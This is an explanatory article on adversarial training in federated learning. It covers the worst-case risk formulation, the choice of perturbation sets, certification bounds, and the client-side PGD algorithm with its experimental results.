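# Adversarial training and worst-case risk guarantees in federated learning

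## Federated learning, adversarial examples and worst-case risk

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. Each client, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a server combines the copies into one shared model. In federated adversarial training, each client first alters its inputs, within a fixed limit, to maximise the model's error, and then trains on the altered inputs. This is meant to help the shared model withstand such alterations once it is in use.

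A model is usually considered robust if its worst-case risk is low, meaning that its average loss stays low even when someone replaces every input with the most damaging permitted version of it. Nobody can compute this risk exactly for a large network, and most of the difficulties in the subject result from this.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. In one experiment, they divided the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST equally among 100 clients. At the start of each round, the server sends the current weights w to ten clients chosen at random. Each client splits its 600 images into batches of ten and takes one step of gradient descent per batch, which moves the weights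 slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After five passes over its data, or 300 steps, the client sends its weights to the server, but never its images. The server then replaces w with the average of the weights it receives.

When clients hold different amounts of data, the server weights each client's parameters by its share of the total data. If a client with 600 examples returns the value 0.5 for some parameter and a client with 200 examples returns 0.9, the new value is 0.6.

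Averaging the weights of two good neural networks can produce a bad one, because the loss is not a convex function of the weights. McMahan and colleagues saw this when they averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random weights. When both had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either original classifier. FedAvg relies on this, since every client in a round starts from the same w.

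Real client data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), although theories of distributed training often assume otherwise. A phone holds one person's messages and photographs, so the distribution of data differs from client to client, and the loss on one client may be a poor guide to the loss over all of them. To imitate an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit before dividing it among the clients, so that most clients had only two of the ten digits. With the training schedule above, a convolutional network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% test accuracy on the sorted data, compared with 20 rounds when the data were shuffled before being divided.

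### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model errs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast method for altering images. It calculates whether the loss rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter, then moves each pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they moved each pixel by 0.25, and a network of the time misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They explained that a change too small to matter in any single pixel can add up over hundreds of pixels to a large change in the output.

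Keeping the data on the clients does not protect against adversarial examples, because the attack works on the finished model. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers without defences, some centrally and some by federated learning, and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes an input in small steps that raise the model's loss, returning it to the permitted region after each step. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test inputs) was 94.26% for the central model and 85.81% for the federated one, and both models' accuracy fell to zero under attack.

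Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) describe *FAT* as the first study to combine adversarial training with federated learning. On handwriting from 3,500 users, plain FedAvg again had zero robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under a stated attack. When the clients trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, robust accuracy rose to 33.69%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.61% to 72.28%. These figures come from the small networks of 2020, but the scheme is still in use. *SAFE* (2026) applies it to brain-computer interfaces. Each client makes adversarial examples from its own data and trains on them, then the server aggregates the weights.

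Federated adversarial training is meant to defend against evasion, in which an attacker alters inputs at test time. It does not remedy poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training itself by planting bad data or sending the server false weights. *Lorica* (2025) points out that most federated adversarial training methods assume honest clients. A dishonest client can also carry out evasion, because it receives the shared weights during training and can use its own copy to find damaging inputs that it then uses against everyone else's.

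### From average risk to worst-case risk

Write L(w; x, y) for the loss of a model with weights w on an input x whose correct label is y. The loss is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Let there be m clients, and let Pᵢ be the distribution from which client i's data come. Ordinary federated learning tries to make the average risk small:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_i}\big[L(w;x,y)\big]$$

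The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, here the average over fresh draws from the client's distribution.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to let an adversary alter each input before anyone computes the loss. The adversary must stay inside a neighbourhood set, the set of altered versions of the input that the model has to withstand. A common choice, and the one used here, is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, in which no coordinate of the input moves by more than ε; other choices suit other threats. With this change the federated objective becomes a minimax problem:

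$$\min_{w} R(w),\qquad R(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_i}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w;x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

For each input, the adversary picks the perturbation δ that raises the loss most (the inner maximisation). The formula averages this loss over each client's inputs, then over the clients, and the trainer chooses the weights w that make the result smallest. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the adversary can pick a different δ for every input, with full knowledge of w, whereas the trainer must choose one w for all inputs and all clients.

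In 2025, Ding, An and colleagues wrote the objective this way in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, giving every client equal weight. Zhang and colleagues weighted each client by its share of the data, as FedAvg does. If the clients differ in size, equal weighting measures risk for the average client, while weighting by data share measures it for the average example. Researchers ought to state which one a robustness claim is about. Both are averages, so either can be low even if the model fails badly on one client. The worst-client risk is a separate quantity, defined as the largest risk for any single client.

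The minimax form is attractive because a small value amounts to a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues observed that if the loss is small even at the worst permitted point, no permitted attack can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses. Under the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label), the loss on a wrong answer is at least log 2, about 0.693. The expected share of inputs that an adversary could turn into errors is therefore at most R(w)/0.693, so a worst-case risk of 0.07 would cap it at about 10%.

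### A linear example

For a linear model, the inner maximisation can be solved by hand. For example, a classifier with weights (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The input (0.4, 0.2), whose correct label is +1, has a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

An adversary who can change each coordinate by at most 0.1 should lower x₁, because its weight is positive, and raise x₂, because its weight is negative. This gives (0.3, 0.3) and a score of 0.3, so the prediction is still correct. If the limit is 0.25, moving as far as possible in the same directions gives (0.15, 0.45) and a score of −0.15, so the prediction is wrong.

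The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε lowers the score by ε times the ℓ₁ norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values), which is 3 here. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.6/3 = 0.2, so no smaller perturbation can change the prediction. The cross-entropy loss for a score s and label +1 is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). It is 0.437 for the unaltered input, 0.554 at radius 0.1 and 0.771 at radius 0.25, which is above the 0.693 threshold where errors begin.

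Goodfellow and colleagues applied this exact solution to a linear classifier (logistic regression) that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% at ε = 0.25. Adversarial training of such a model minimises the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s)), where s is now the score multiplied by the correct label. This favours weights whose ℓ₁ norm is small compared with the scores they produce. There is no such formula for deep networks, and their loss has many local maxima within the neighbourhood, so a search can stop at a point that is bad but not the worst.

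### Three parts of the worst-case risk

Suppose that training has ended with some weights w. Let A(w) be the average loss on the adversarial examples that the clients' search found around their training inputs. Let T(w) be the average loss at the true worst points around those same inputs, and let R(w) be the worst-case risk on the underlying distributions, as above. Then

$$R(w)=A(w)+\big[T(w)-A(w)\big]+\big[R(w)-T(w)\big]$$

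This is true by arithmetic, whatever the model. Its use is that training acts directly on A(w) alone.

The difference T(w) − A(w) is the amount by which the true maximum loss exceeds the loss that the search found. It can't be negative, because the search returns a point inside the neighbourhood. In the linear example, a search at radius 0.25 that changes only x₁ reaches (0.15, 0.2), where the score is 0.1 and the loss is 0.644, so the prediction looks safe. The true maximum is 0.771, which is 0.127 higher, and the prediction there is wrong. The difference can grow during training if the weights move to a region where the gradients are a poor guide for the search, a problem known as gradient masking.

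Some evidence suggests that a good search finds losses close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses for a given image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist that gradient methods rarely find.

The remaining part, R(w) − T(w), is the generalisation gap, the difference between the risk on the underlying distributions and the risk on the training data. Adversarial training seems to widen it. Mądry and Kolter's 2018 tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, compares training and test curves for the two methods, and the gap was small for ordinary training and large for adversarial training. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Federated Adversarial Learning*, an ICML 2026 paper, derives bounds for the federated case under which stronger attacks can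 degrade generalisation. A growing bound does not prove that the gap itself grows. But if practice follows the theory, a trainer who strengthens the search to shrink T(w) − A(w) may widen R(w) − T(w).

### Bounds from below and from above

Since the true maximum is infeasible to compute, researchers bound it from below and above. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that, for any single input, the loss at the point an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A program called a verifier provides an upper bound by computing limits on the network's outputs over the entire neighbourhood at once. If the upper bound is low enough, it yields a certificate, which is a proof that no point in the neighbourhood changes the prediction.

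A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at that input. A failed attack does not prove robustness, because the network may still be vulnerable to a more effective attack or one that nobody has tried (*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, 2024). A certificate, by contrast, rules out all attacks within the stated neighbourhood. Failure to obtain a certificate is only weak evidence of vulnerability, since the verifier may be too imprecise to prove robustness.

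The linear model shows how an input can resist every attack yet receive no certificate. A verifier that uses only the number of coordinates and the size of the largest weight, both equal to two, bounds the drop in the score by 4ε. At radius 0.1, this bound leaves a score of at least 0.2, which is enough for a certificate. At radius 0.18, it leaves only −0.12, so the verifier gives no certificate, although the true worst score is 0.06 and every attack will fail.

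The bounds for accuracy are the reverse of those for risk. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, as *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) states. If an attack makes the model err on 40 of 100 test inputs and a verifier certifies 35 correct predictions, the worst-case accuracy on those inputs is between 35% and 60%.

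A stronger attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy and brings it closer to the true value. When Zizzo and colleagues retested the same handwriting models with 40 random restarts and 100 steps of PGD, measured robust accuracy dropped by 10 to 20%.

Running an attack and a verifier on the clients' training data gives lower and upper bounds only on T(w). Running them on fresh inputs from every client, with clients weighted as in the objective, bounds R(w) up to sampling error, and so accounts for the generalisation gap.

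## Choosing the neighbourhood the model must withstand

A low worst-case risk protects only against the alterations included in the maximum, so the trainer must first decide which ones to include. The ℓ∞ ball suits an attacker who tampers with images one at a time, but it poorly describes a hospital scanner that brightens every image by the same amount. It also does not account for the possibility that most inputs will come from a kind of client that supplied little of the training data once the model is in use.

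The table compares five sets from the literature on robust and federated learning.

| Set | What the adversary picks | Limit | Where the maximum stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓp ball around each input | A separate shift δ for every input | ℓp norm of δ at most ε | On each input, before any averaging |
| One shift per client | One δ, added to all of a client's inputs | Norm of δ at most ε | On each client, after averaging the loss over its inputs |
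| One affine transformation per client | A matrix Λ and a shift δ that turn every input x into Λx + δ | Λ close to the identity matrix, δ short | On each client, after averaging the loss over its inputs |
| Wasserstein ball | A new distribution for a client's data | Wasserstein distance from the old distribution at most ε | On each client, over whole distributions |
| All client mixtures | The share of the test data that comes from each client | Shares are non-negative and sum to 1 | Once, over the weighted sum of the clients' risks |

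### A ball around each input

A bound on the ℓ∞ norm limits each coordinate of the change δ separately, a bound on the ℓ₂ norm limits its ordinary length, and a bound on the ℓ₁ norm limits the sum of its absolute coordinates. At equal radius, the ℓ₁ ball lies inside the ℓ₂ ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so the ℓ∞ adversary is the most powerful of the three.

In the earlier linear example, with weights (2, −1) and input (0.4, 0.2), an ℓ∞ adversary needed a radius of 0.2 to bring the score to zero. An ℓ₂ adversary needs 0.268 and an ℓ₁ adversary needs 0.3. In general, an ℓp adversary with radius ε can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, a rule used in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018). Here that is 3ε for ℓ∞, 2.236ε for ℓ₂ and 2ε for ℓ₁. The claim that the prediction is robust at radius 0.25 is therefore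 true for ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ but false for ℓ∞, so a robustness claim must specify the norm as well as the radius.

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) uses a single definition that covers every ℓp ball with p ≥ 1. The neighbourhood of x consists of every x + δ with δ in a fixed set, which must be closed, convex and symmetric about the origin. Because this set is the same for every input, the definition doesn't cover neighbourhoods such as all rotations of an image by up to ten degrees, where the change to the pixels depends on the image.

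### What the usual radii stand for

For pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual ℓ∞ radii are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, the values that Mądry and colleagues used. Image files commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range, which is hard to notice in a photograph.

A radius of 0.3 is much larger, and people can easily see the change. It is tolerable on MNIST because most pixels there are nearly black or nearly white. A black pixel can rise to 0.3 at most and a white one can fall to 0.7 at most, so anyone can recover the digit by rounding. At a radius of 0.5, the adversary could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could do better than guess. Both numbers are conventions for comparing methods, not estimates of what an attacker could do in a particular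 application. Someone training a model on medical records or sensor readings has to choose a radius based on knowledge of the data.

The radius also depends on the scale of the inputs. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a change of eight steps is 16/255. In federated learning, clients often standardise their own data, so the same ε can represent different radii without anyone noticing. Suppose one client divides its inputs by a standard deviation of 0.2 and another by 0.4, and both train with ε = 0.1 on the standardised values. In the original units, the first client defends against changes of up to 0.02 and the second against changes of up to 0.04. It seems safer to fix ε in the original units and let each client convert it.

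The distance between inputs with different labels limits how large the radius ε can sensibly be. If two such inputs are no more than 2ε apart, both neighbourhoods contain the midpoint between them, and the adversary can move both inputs there. The model then makes the same prediction for both, so it is wrong on at least one, and the average cross-entropy loss on the pair is at least ln 2 (about 0.693) whatever the weights. When the two inputs belong to different clients, neither client can detect the conflict from its own data.

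A larger radius may also increase disagreement between clients. Ding and colleagues give an upper bound on the difference between one client's gradient and the gradient of the overall objective. This bound grows linearly with ε for a given distance between the data distributions, though the actual difference may grow more slowly.

### One change for all of a client's inputs

Suppose now that the adversary must add the same δ to many inputs. The limit on δ is unchanged, but the maximum moves outside the average over inputs. If it moves outside the average over clients as well, a single δ has to serve for everyone. For any one norm and radius, the three risks stand in a fixed order:

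$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{P_i}\big[L(w;x+\delta,y)\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{P_i}\big[L(w;x+\delta,y)\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{P_i}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(w;x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Both steps hold because an adversary with separate choices can make them all equal, and so can do at least as much harm as one with a single choice. A bound on the rightmost risk therefore also bounds the other two, but a bound on either of them does not bound the rightmost.

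A two-point example shows how large the difference can be. The same linear classifier gives the point (0.4, 0.2), with label +1, a score of 0.6, and the point (0.1, 0.8), with label −1, a score of −0.6. Both predictions are correct, and the loss on each is 0.437. With ε = 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm, an adversary who perturbs the points separately can lower the first score by 0.75 and raise the second by 0.75, which makes both predictions wrong and increases the average loss to 0.771.

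A shared shift moves both scores in the same direction, so it cannot make the classifier err on both points. If it lowers the scores by 0.75, the first becomes −0.15, which is wrong, and the second becomes −1.35, which is correct by a wider margin than before. The two margins change by equal and opposite amounts, but the average loss still rises a little, to 0.501, because the loss grows faster when a margin shrinks than it falls when a margin widens.

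If the two points belong to two different clients, one shift per client does as much damage as separate perturbations, 0.771, because each client has only one point. One shift shared by all clients still reaches only 0.501. For a linear classifier, one shift per client also does as much damage as separate perturbations whenever each client has examples of only one of two classes, because the same shift is the worst for all of that client's inputs. So on strongly non-IID data, a shift per client may be nearly as harmful as a perturbation per input.

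*A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (Sun and Wei, 2022) uses the weakest of the three adversaries. In its regression test, a single shift of ℓ₂ length at most 1 is added to every input on every client. The paper calls this robustness under the worst contamination by gross noise, which is true only if the noise is a constant offset. Suppose a linear model of weight 1 has errors of 1 and −1 on two examples, for a mean squared error of 1. The worst shared shift changes the errors to 2 and 0, which raises the mean squared error to 2. If each example can be shifted separately, the errors become 2 and −2, and the mean squared error rises to 4.

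*Robust Federated Learning* (Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues, 2020) models each client's distortion as an affine transformation, which multiplies as well as adds, so client i's input x becomes Λᵢx + δᵢ. An example is phone cameras, each of which distorts all of its owner's pictures in the same way through its own brightness, contrast or blur. The Frobenius norm of Λᵢ − I (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), where I is the identity matrix, may be at most ε₁, and the ℓ₂ length of δᵢ at most ε₂. If Λᵢ = I, the transformation reduces to one shift per client.

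The limit ε₁ is difficult to interpret because it restricts some distortions much more than others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and raising the contrast by 10% multiplies each of them by 1.1. The matrix that does this differs from the identity by a Frobenius norm of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. In one series of tests, Reisizadeh and colleagues set ε₁ to 0.4, which permits a uniform contrast change, the kind of distortion that motivates the set, of only 0.7%. The same limit permits a stranger distortion, in which a matrix mixes the pixels and moves one particular image by 40% of its own length.

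Reisizadeh and colleagues present affine changes as a stronger test than purely additive ones, which is true if the additive change is one shift per client, but not if each input has its own perturbation and the radius is large enough. An affine transformation moves x by at most ε₁‖x‖₂ + ε₂, so an ℓ₂ ball of that radius around each input contains every point the transformation can reach.

### Moving a whole distribution

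The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far probability mass must move to turn one into the other. Think of each distribution as a heap of sand. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average distance that the grains travel. The p-Wasserstein distance replaces this average with the pth root of the average pth power of the distances, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance replaces it with the longest distance any grain travels.

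For example, suppose one distribution has half its inputs at 0 and half at 1, and another has half at 0.2 and half at 1. The optimal transport plan moves half the inputs by 0.2 and leaves the rest in place. The 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.1, the 2-Wasserstein distance is about 0.141 and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 0.2.

A Wasserstein ball of radius ε around Pᵢ contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of Pᵢ. Training against the worst distribution in such a ball is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. Tu and colleagues derive the link between this training and adversarial examples in three steps.

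1. Fix w. For each example (x, y), let x\* be the worst point in the ε-ball around x, and let Q be the distribution of (x\*, y) when (x, y) comes from Pᵢ. The ordinary expected loss under Q equals the worst-case risk under Pᵢ.
2. Moving every x to its x\* is one way to turn Pᵢ into Q. No input travels further than ε and no label changes, so the cheapest plan costs at most ε, and Q lies in the Wasserstein ball.
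3. The worst distribution in the ball is at least as bad as Q, because Q is one of its members.

Averaging over the clients gives

$$R(w)\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\sup_{Q_i:\,W_1(P_i,Q_i)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q_i}\big[L(w;x,y)\big]$$

Here W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, and sup is the maximum risk, or the value the risks approach if no distribution attains a maximum. The distribution Q depends on w because different models have different worst points. Tu and colleagues therefore bound the risk over the entire ball and base their generalisation bound on this.

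The inequality holds for every p ≥ 1, but for p = 1 it can be very loose, because the budget limits only the average movement, which the adversary can distribute unevenly. Suppose that all of a client's inputs are at (0.4, 0.2). With ε = 0.1, perturbing each input separately causes the linear classifier no errors. An adversary with a 1-Wasserstein budget of 0.1 can move 49% of the inputs by 0.204 each and leave the rest in place, which makes the model misclassify every input that moved. The adversary can also change labels. If each change counts as a movement of 1, as Tu and colleagues allow, the same budget is enough to flip a tenth of the labels.

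In the ∞-Wasserstein ball, no input may move further than ε. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that, if the labels stay fixed, the worst expected loss over this ball equals the expected loss when each input is adversarially perturbed separately within radius ε. Federated adversarial training is therefore distributionally robust in this sense. However, a low worst-case risk over ε-balls does not imply a low risk over the larger 1-Wasserstein ball.

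The trainer can also draw either one ball around each client's distribution or a single ball around the pooled data, and this choice affects how far the adversary can move one client's inputs. With ten clients of equal size and a pooled 1-Wasserstein budget of 0.1, the adversary can move every input of one client by 1.0 if it leaves the other nine alone. If each client has its own ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can move that client's inputs by only 0.1 on average.

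### Mixtures of the clients

In all the sets so far, the adversary alters the clients' data. It can instead leave the data unchanged and vary the weight given to each client. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) question why each client's share of the training data should match its share in later use, since a phone's participation in training may depend on whether it is charging or has a connection. They look for a model that does well under any mixture of the client distributions.

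Let Rᵢ(w) be client i's risk, and let λᵢ be its share in the mixture. The risk on the mixture is the sum of the λᵢRᵢ(w). Replacing every Rᵢ(w) by the largest of them can only raise this sum, and since the shares add up to 1, the result is that largest risk. A mixture that consists entirely of the worst client attains it. Hence

$$\max_{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i R_i(w)=\max_{i}R_i(w)$$

So guarding against all mixtures is the same as guarding the worst client.

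Suppose that two clients have robust losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and that the first holds 90% of the data. The data-weighted average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, well below the second client's loss. If the trainer knows that the second client will never supply more than 30% of the inputs, it is enough to consider mixtures that give that client a weight of at most 0.3. The worst loss over those mixtures is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

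These are robust losses, so the example already combines two maxima, one over perturbations of each input and one over the shares. Mixing the clients' ordinary risks would not protect against altered inputs. When there are very many clients, Mohri and colleagues prefer to mix clusters of clients, since a single client may have too few examples to estimate its risk well.

### Perturbations outside the set

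A bound for one set of perturbations gives no assurance about perturbations outside it. Shifting an MNIST digit one pixel to the right is hardly noticeable to a person, but it can change pixels along the edge of a stroke from black to white. That is a change of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so a certificate at radius 0.3 doesn't apply. Changing the norm doesn't avoid the problem. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ₂ ball needs a radius of at least about 1.74 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and an ℓ₂ ball that large also lets the adversary change a single pixel value from 0 to 1.

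Reisizadeh and colleagues found signs of this in practice. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients and compared models trained with PGD on separate ℓ₂ perturbations with models trained on affine changes. The PGD-trained models mostly did worse under affine attack. This isn't surprising, because the radius in their PGD training was 5% of the average ℓ₂ norm of an image, whereas an affine transformation with ε₁ = 0.4 can move an image by 40% of its norm.

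In the other direction, the models trained on affine changes roughly matched the PGD-trained ones under ℓ₂ attack in almost all cases. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that affine shifts can cover the changes that norm-bounded perturbations cause. Their evidence comes from one 100-step attack on a few image networks from 2020, and no general inequality supports the conclusion. A ball around each input can contain the affine changes, but a low risk under one transformation per client does not bound the risk when the adversary may change every input differently.

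## Running adversarial training on the clients

Once the trainer has chosen the neighbourhood set, federated adversarial training changes FedAvg only by adding an inner maximisation on the client before each weight update. This is easy to program, but every update takes several times as much computation, and it can make training unstable.

### The algorithm, line by line

Before training, the clients agree on the radius ε, the number n and size α of the attack steps, the share ρ of inputs to attack, the learning rate η, and the number E of local epochs (passes over a client's own data in each round). With an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around each input, one round goes as follows.

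1. The server chooses the clients for the round and sends them the current weights w.
2. Client i sets its local weights wᵢ equal to w and splits its data into batches.
3. From each batch, the client picks a share ρ of the inputs to attack and leaves the others as they are.
4. For each input x that it attacks, the client draws a random starting perturbation δ inside the ball. It then repeats this update n times, while the weights stay fixed:

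$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(w_i;x+\delta,y)\big)$$

5. The client moves wᵢ by one step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, on the average loss over the batch. It uses x + δ for the inputs it attacked and x for the rest.
6. The client repeats steps 3 to 5 for every batch and goes through its data E times. It then sends wᵢ to the server, but neither its inputs nor its perturbations.
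7. The server replaces w with the average of the wᵢ, weighted by how much data each client holds.

Step 4 is PGD. If a coordinate of δ leaves the interval from −ε to ε, the clip moves it back to the nearest endpoint. Take the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) again, and an input (0.25, −0.1) with label +1, whose score is 0.6. With ε = 0.25 and steps of 0.1, a search that starts at the input moves to (0.15, 0) and then to (0.05, 0.1), where the score is 0. The third step would leave the ball, so the clip stops it at (0, 0.15), where the score is −0.15, the lowest in the ball.

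The n steps of size α must together be long enough to cross the neighbourhood. From the centre, nα must be at least ε. From a random start near one face, nα may need to be almost 2ε to reach the opposite face.

The clients minimise the training loss ρA + (1 − ρ)C, where ρ is the share of adversarial examples in the training data, A is the average loss on those examples and C is the average loss on clean inputs. Since C cannot be negative, A is at most the training loss divided by ρ. A training loss of 0.2 therefore limits A to 0.4 when ρ is 0.5, but only to 2 when ρ is 0.1, which is too loose to be useful as a guarantee.

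### Why the client follows the gradient at the worst point

In step 5, the client treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 justifies this. Write φ(w) for the largest loss in the neighbourhood of one input:

$$\varphi(w)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w;x+\delta,y)$$

Suppose that the gradient of L with respect to the weights varies continuously with both w and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ\* attains the maximum, then

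$$\nabla\varphi(w)=\nabla_w L(w;x+\delta^*,y)$$

So the client can find the worst point δ\*, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual. Intuitively, a small change in the weights may move δ\* a little, but moving a small distance from a maximum has almost no effect on the loss.

In the linear example, as long as the first weight w₁ stays positive and the second weight w₂ stays negative, the worst point is (0, 0.15) and the worst score is 0.15w₂. The gradient of this score with respect to the weights is (0, 0.15), the same gradient the client gets by holding the worst point fixed.

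If PGD misses the worst point, an update can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose the search changes only the first coordinate and stops at (0, −0.1), where the loss is 0.644. One gradient step there, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to (2, −1.0475). The loss at that point, which is the only loss the client sees, falls to 0.642, but the true worst loss rises from 0.771 to 0.775. A step at the true worst point would have lowered it to 0.764. The second coordinate is negative at the point found and positive at the worst point, so a change in the second weight that reduces the loss at one increases it at the other.

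The theorem also requires the worst point to be unique. Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* that the maximiser can jump from one corner of the set to another as the weights change, and that φ may have no gradient where it jumps. In the linear classifier this happens when a weight passes through zero, because neither raising nor lowering that coordinate then changes the loss. If two different perturbations tie for worst, a step that lowers the loss at one may raise it at the other. For a deep network nobody can check that the worst point is unique or that PGD has found it. Danskin's theorem is a good reason to search hard for the worst perturbation, but it does not prove that an update lowers the worst-case loss.

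### The first federated experiments

In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues compared this algorithm with adversarial training on pooled data, using three standard image sets. They divided each set equally among 51 clients, all of which took part in every round, and attacked half the images in each batch. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Data | Radius | PGD steps | Robust, central | Robust, federated | Clean, central | Clean, federated |
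|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 of 0.01 | 92.76 | 90.92 | 99.15 | 99.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 15 of 0.01 | 80.35 | 69.41 | 89.33 | 88.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 of 2/255 | 38.58 | 35.59 | 75.20 | 70.29 |

Federated training lowered robust accuracy by three points on CIFAR-10 and by eleven on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by less than one point, so it did not reveal the loss in robustness. The Fashion-MNIST attack also used only 15 steps. Together they add up to exactly 0.15, the radius of the perturbation ball, so a search from the centre reaches the edge only if it never changes direction.

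Conditions were unusually favourable to federation, because each client sent its weights to the server after a single batch of 64 images. One round covered 3,264 images, so one pass over the 60,000 images of MNIST took about 18 rounds. In McMahan and colleagues' experiment, each client took 300 steps before sending its weights. Clients that take one step from the same starting weights have no time to drift apart. If they use plain gradient descent, averaging their weights gives exactly the same result as one step on the pooled batch. Zizzo and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient, so the match was only approximate. The small gap on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about clients that train for whole epochs between rounds.

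Their second set of experiments was closer to normal practice and used FE-MNIST, the handwriting dataset with 62 classes of digits and letters. Three users took part in each round, and each trained for a full epoch with batches of ten, a radius of 0.3 and up to 40 PGD steps. When half or all of the inputs were adversarial from the start, training was unstable and never converged.

Starting with a low ratio solved the problem. With a ratio of 0.1 for the first 200 rounds and 0.8 for the next 2,300, robust accuracy reached 33.69%. Switching to 0.5 instead gave 27.68%, and 0.8 was the best of the values tried between 0.5 and 0.9. Waiting until round 400 to switch slowed convergence considerably. The low initial ratio probably helps because an untrained network has no reliable features yet, and an adversary with a radius of 0.3 can cancel weak ones as soon as they appear.

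Central training on the same data also failed to converge at ratios of 0.5 and 1, so federation alone did not cause the failure. With a gradual start, central training reached 37.21% robust and 82.11% clean accuracy, about 3.5 and 10 points more than the federated model. Federation therefore lowered clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. Some of the loss may be due to the optimiser, because the central run used Adam and the clients used plain gradient descent.

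Finding a schedule like this takes repeated training runs. Zizzo and colleagues concede that this careful tuning isn't feasible in every federation, since the data are not readily accessible. Someone training a model on hospital records, for example, may get only a few attempts.

### How many attack steps to take

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. With n steps on a share ρ of the inputs, an update takes about ρn + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Ten steps on every input multiply the computation by 11. On FE-MNIST, 40 steps on 80% of the inputs multiply it by 33.

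Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *FedProphet* that more steps in the training attack usually give a more robust model. A stronger attack can also lower clean accuracy. In *Lorica*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the PGD strength in training from level 3 to level 10 increased robust accuracy from 50.66% to 57.52% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. Raising it again to level 15 added only 1.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

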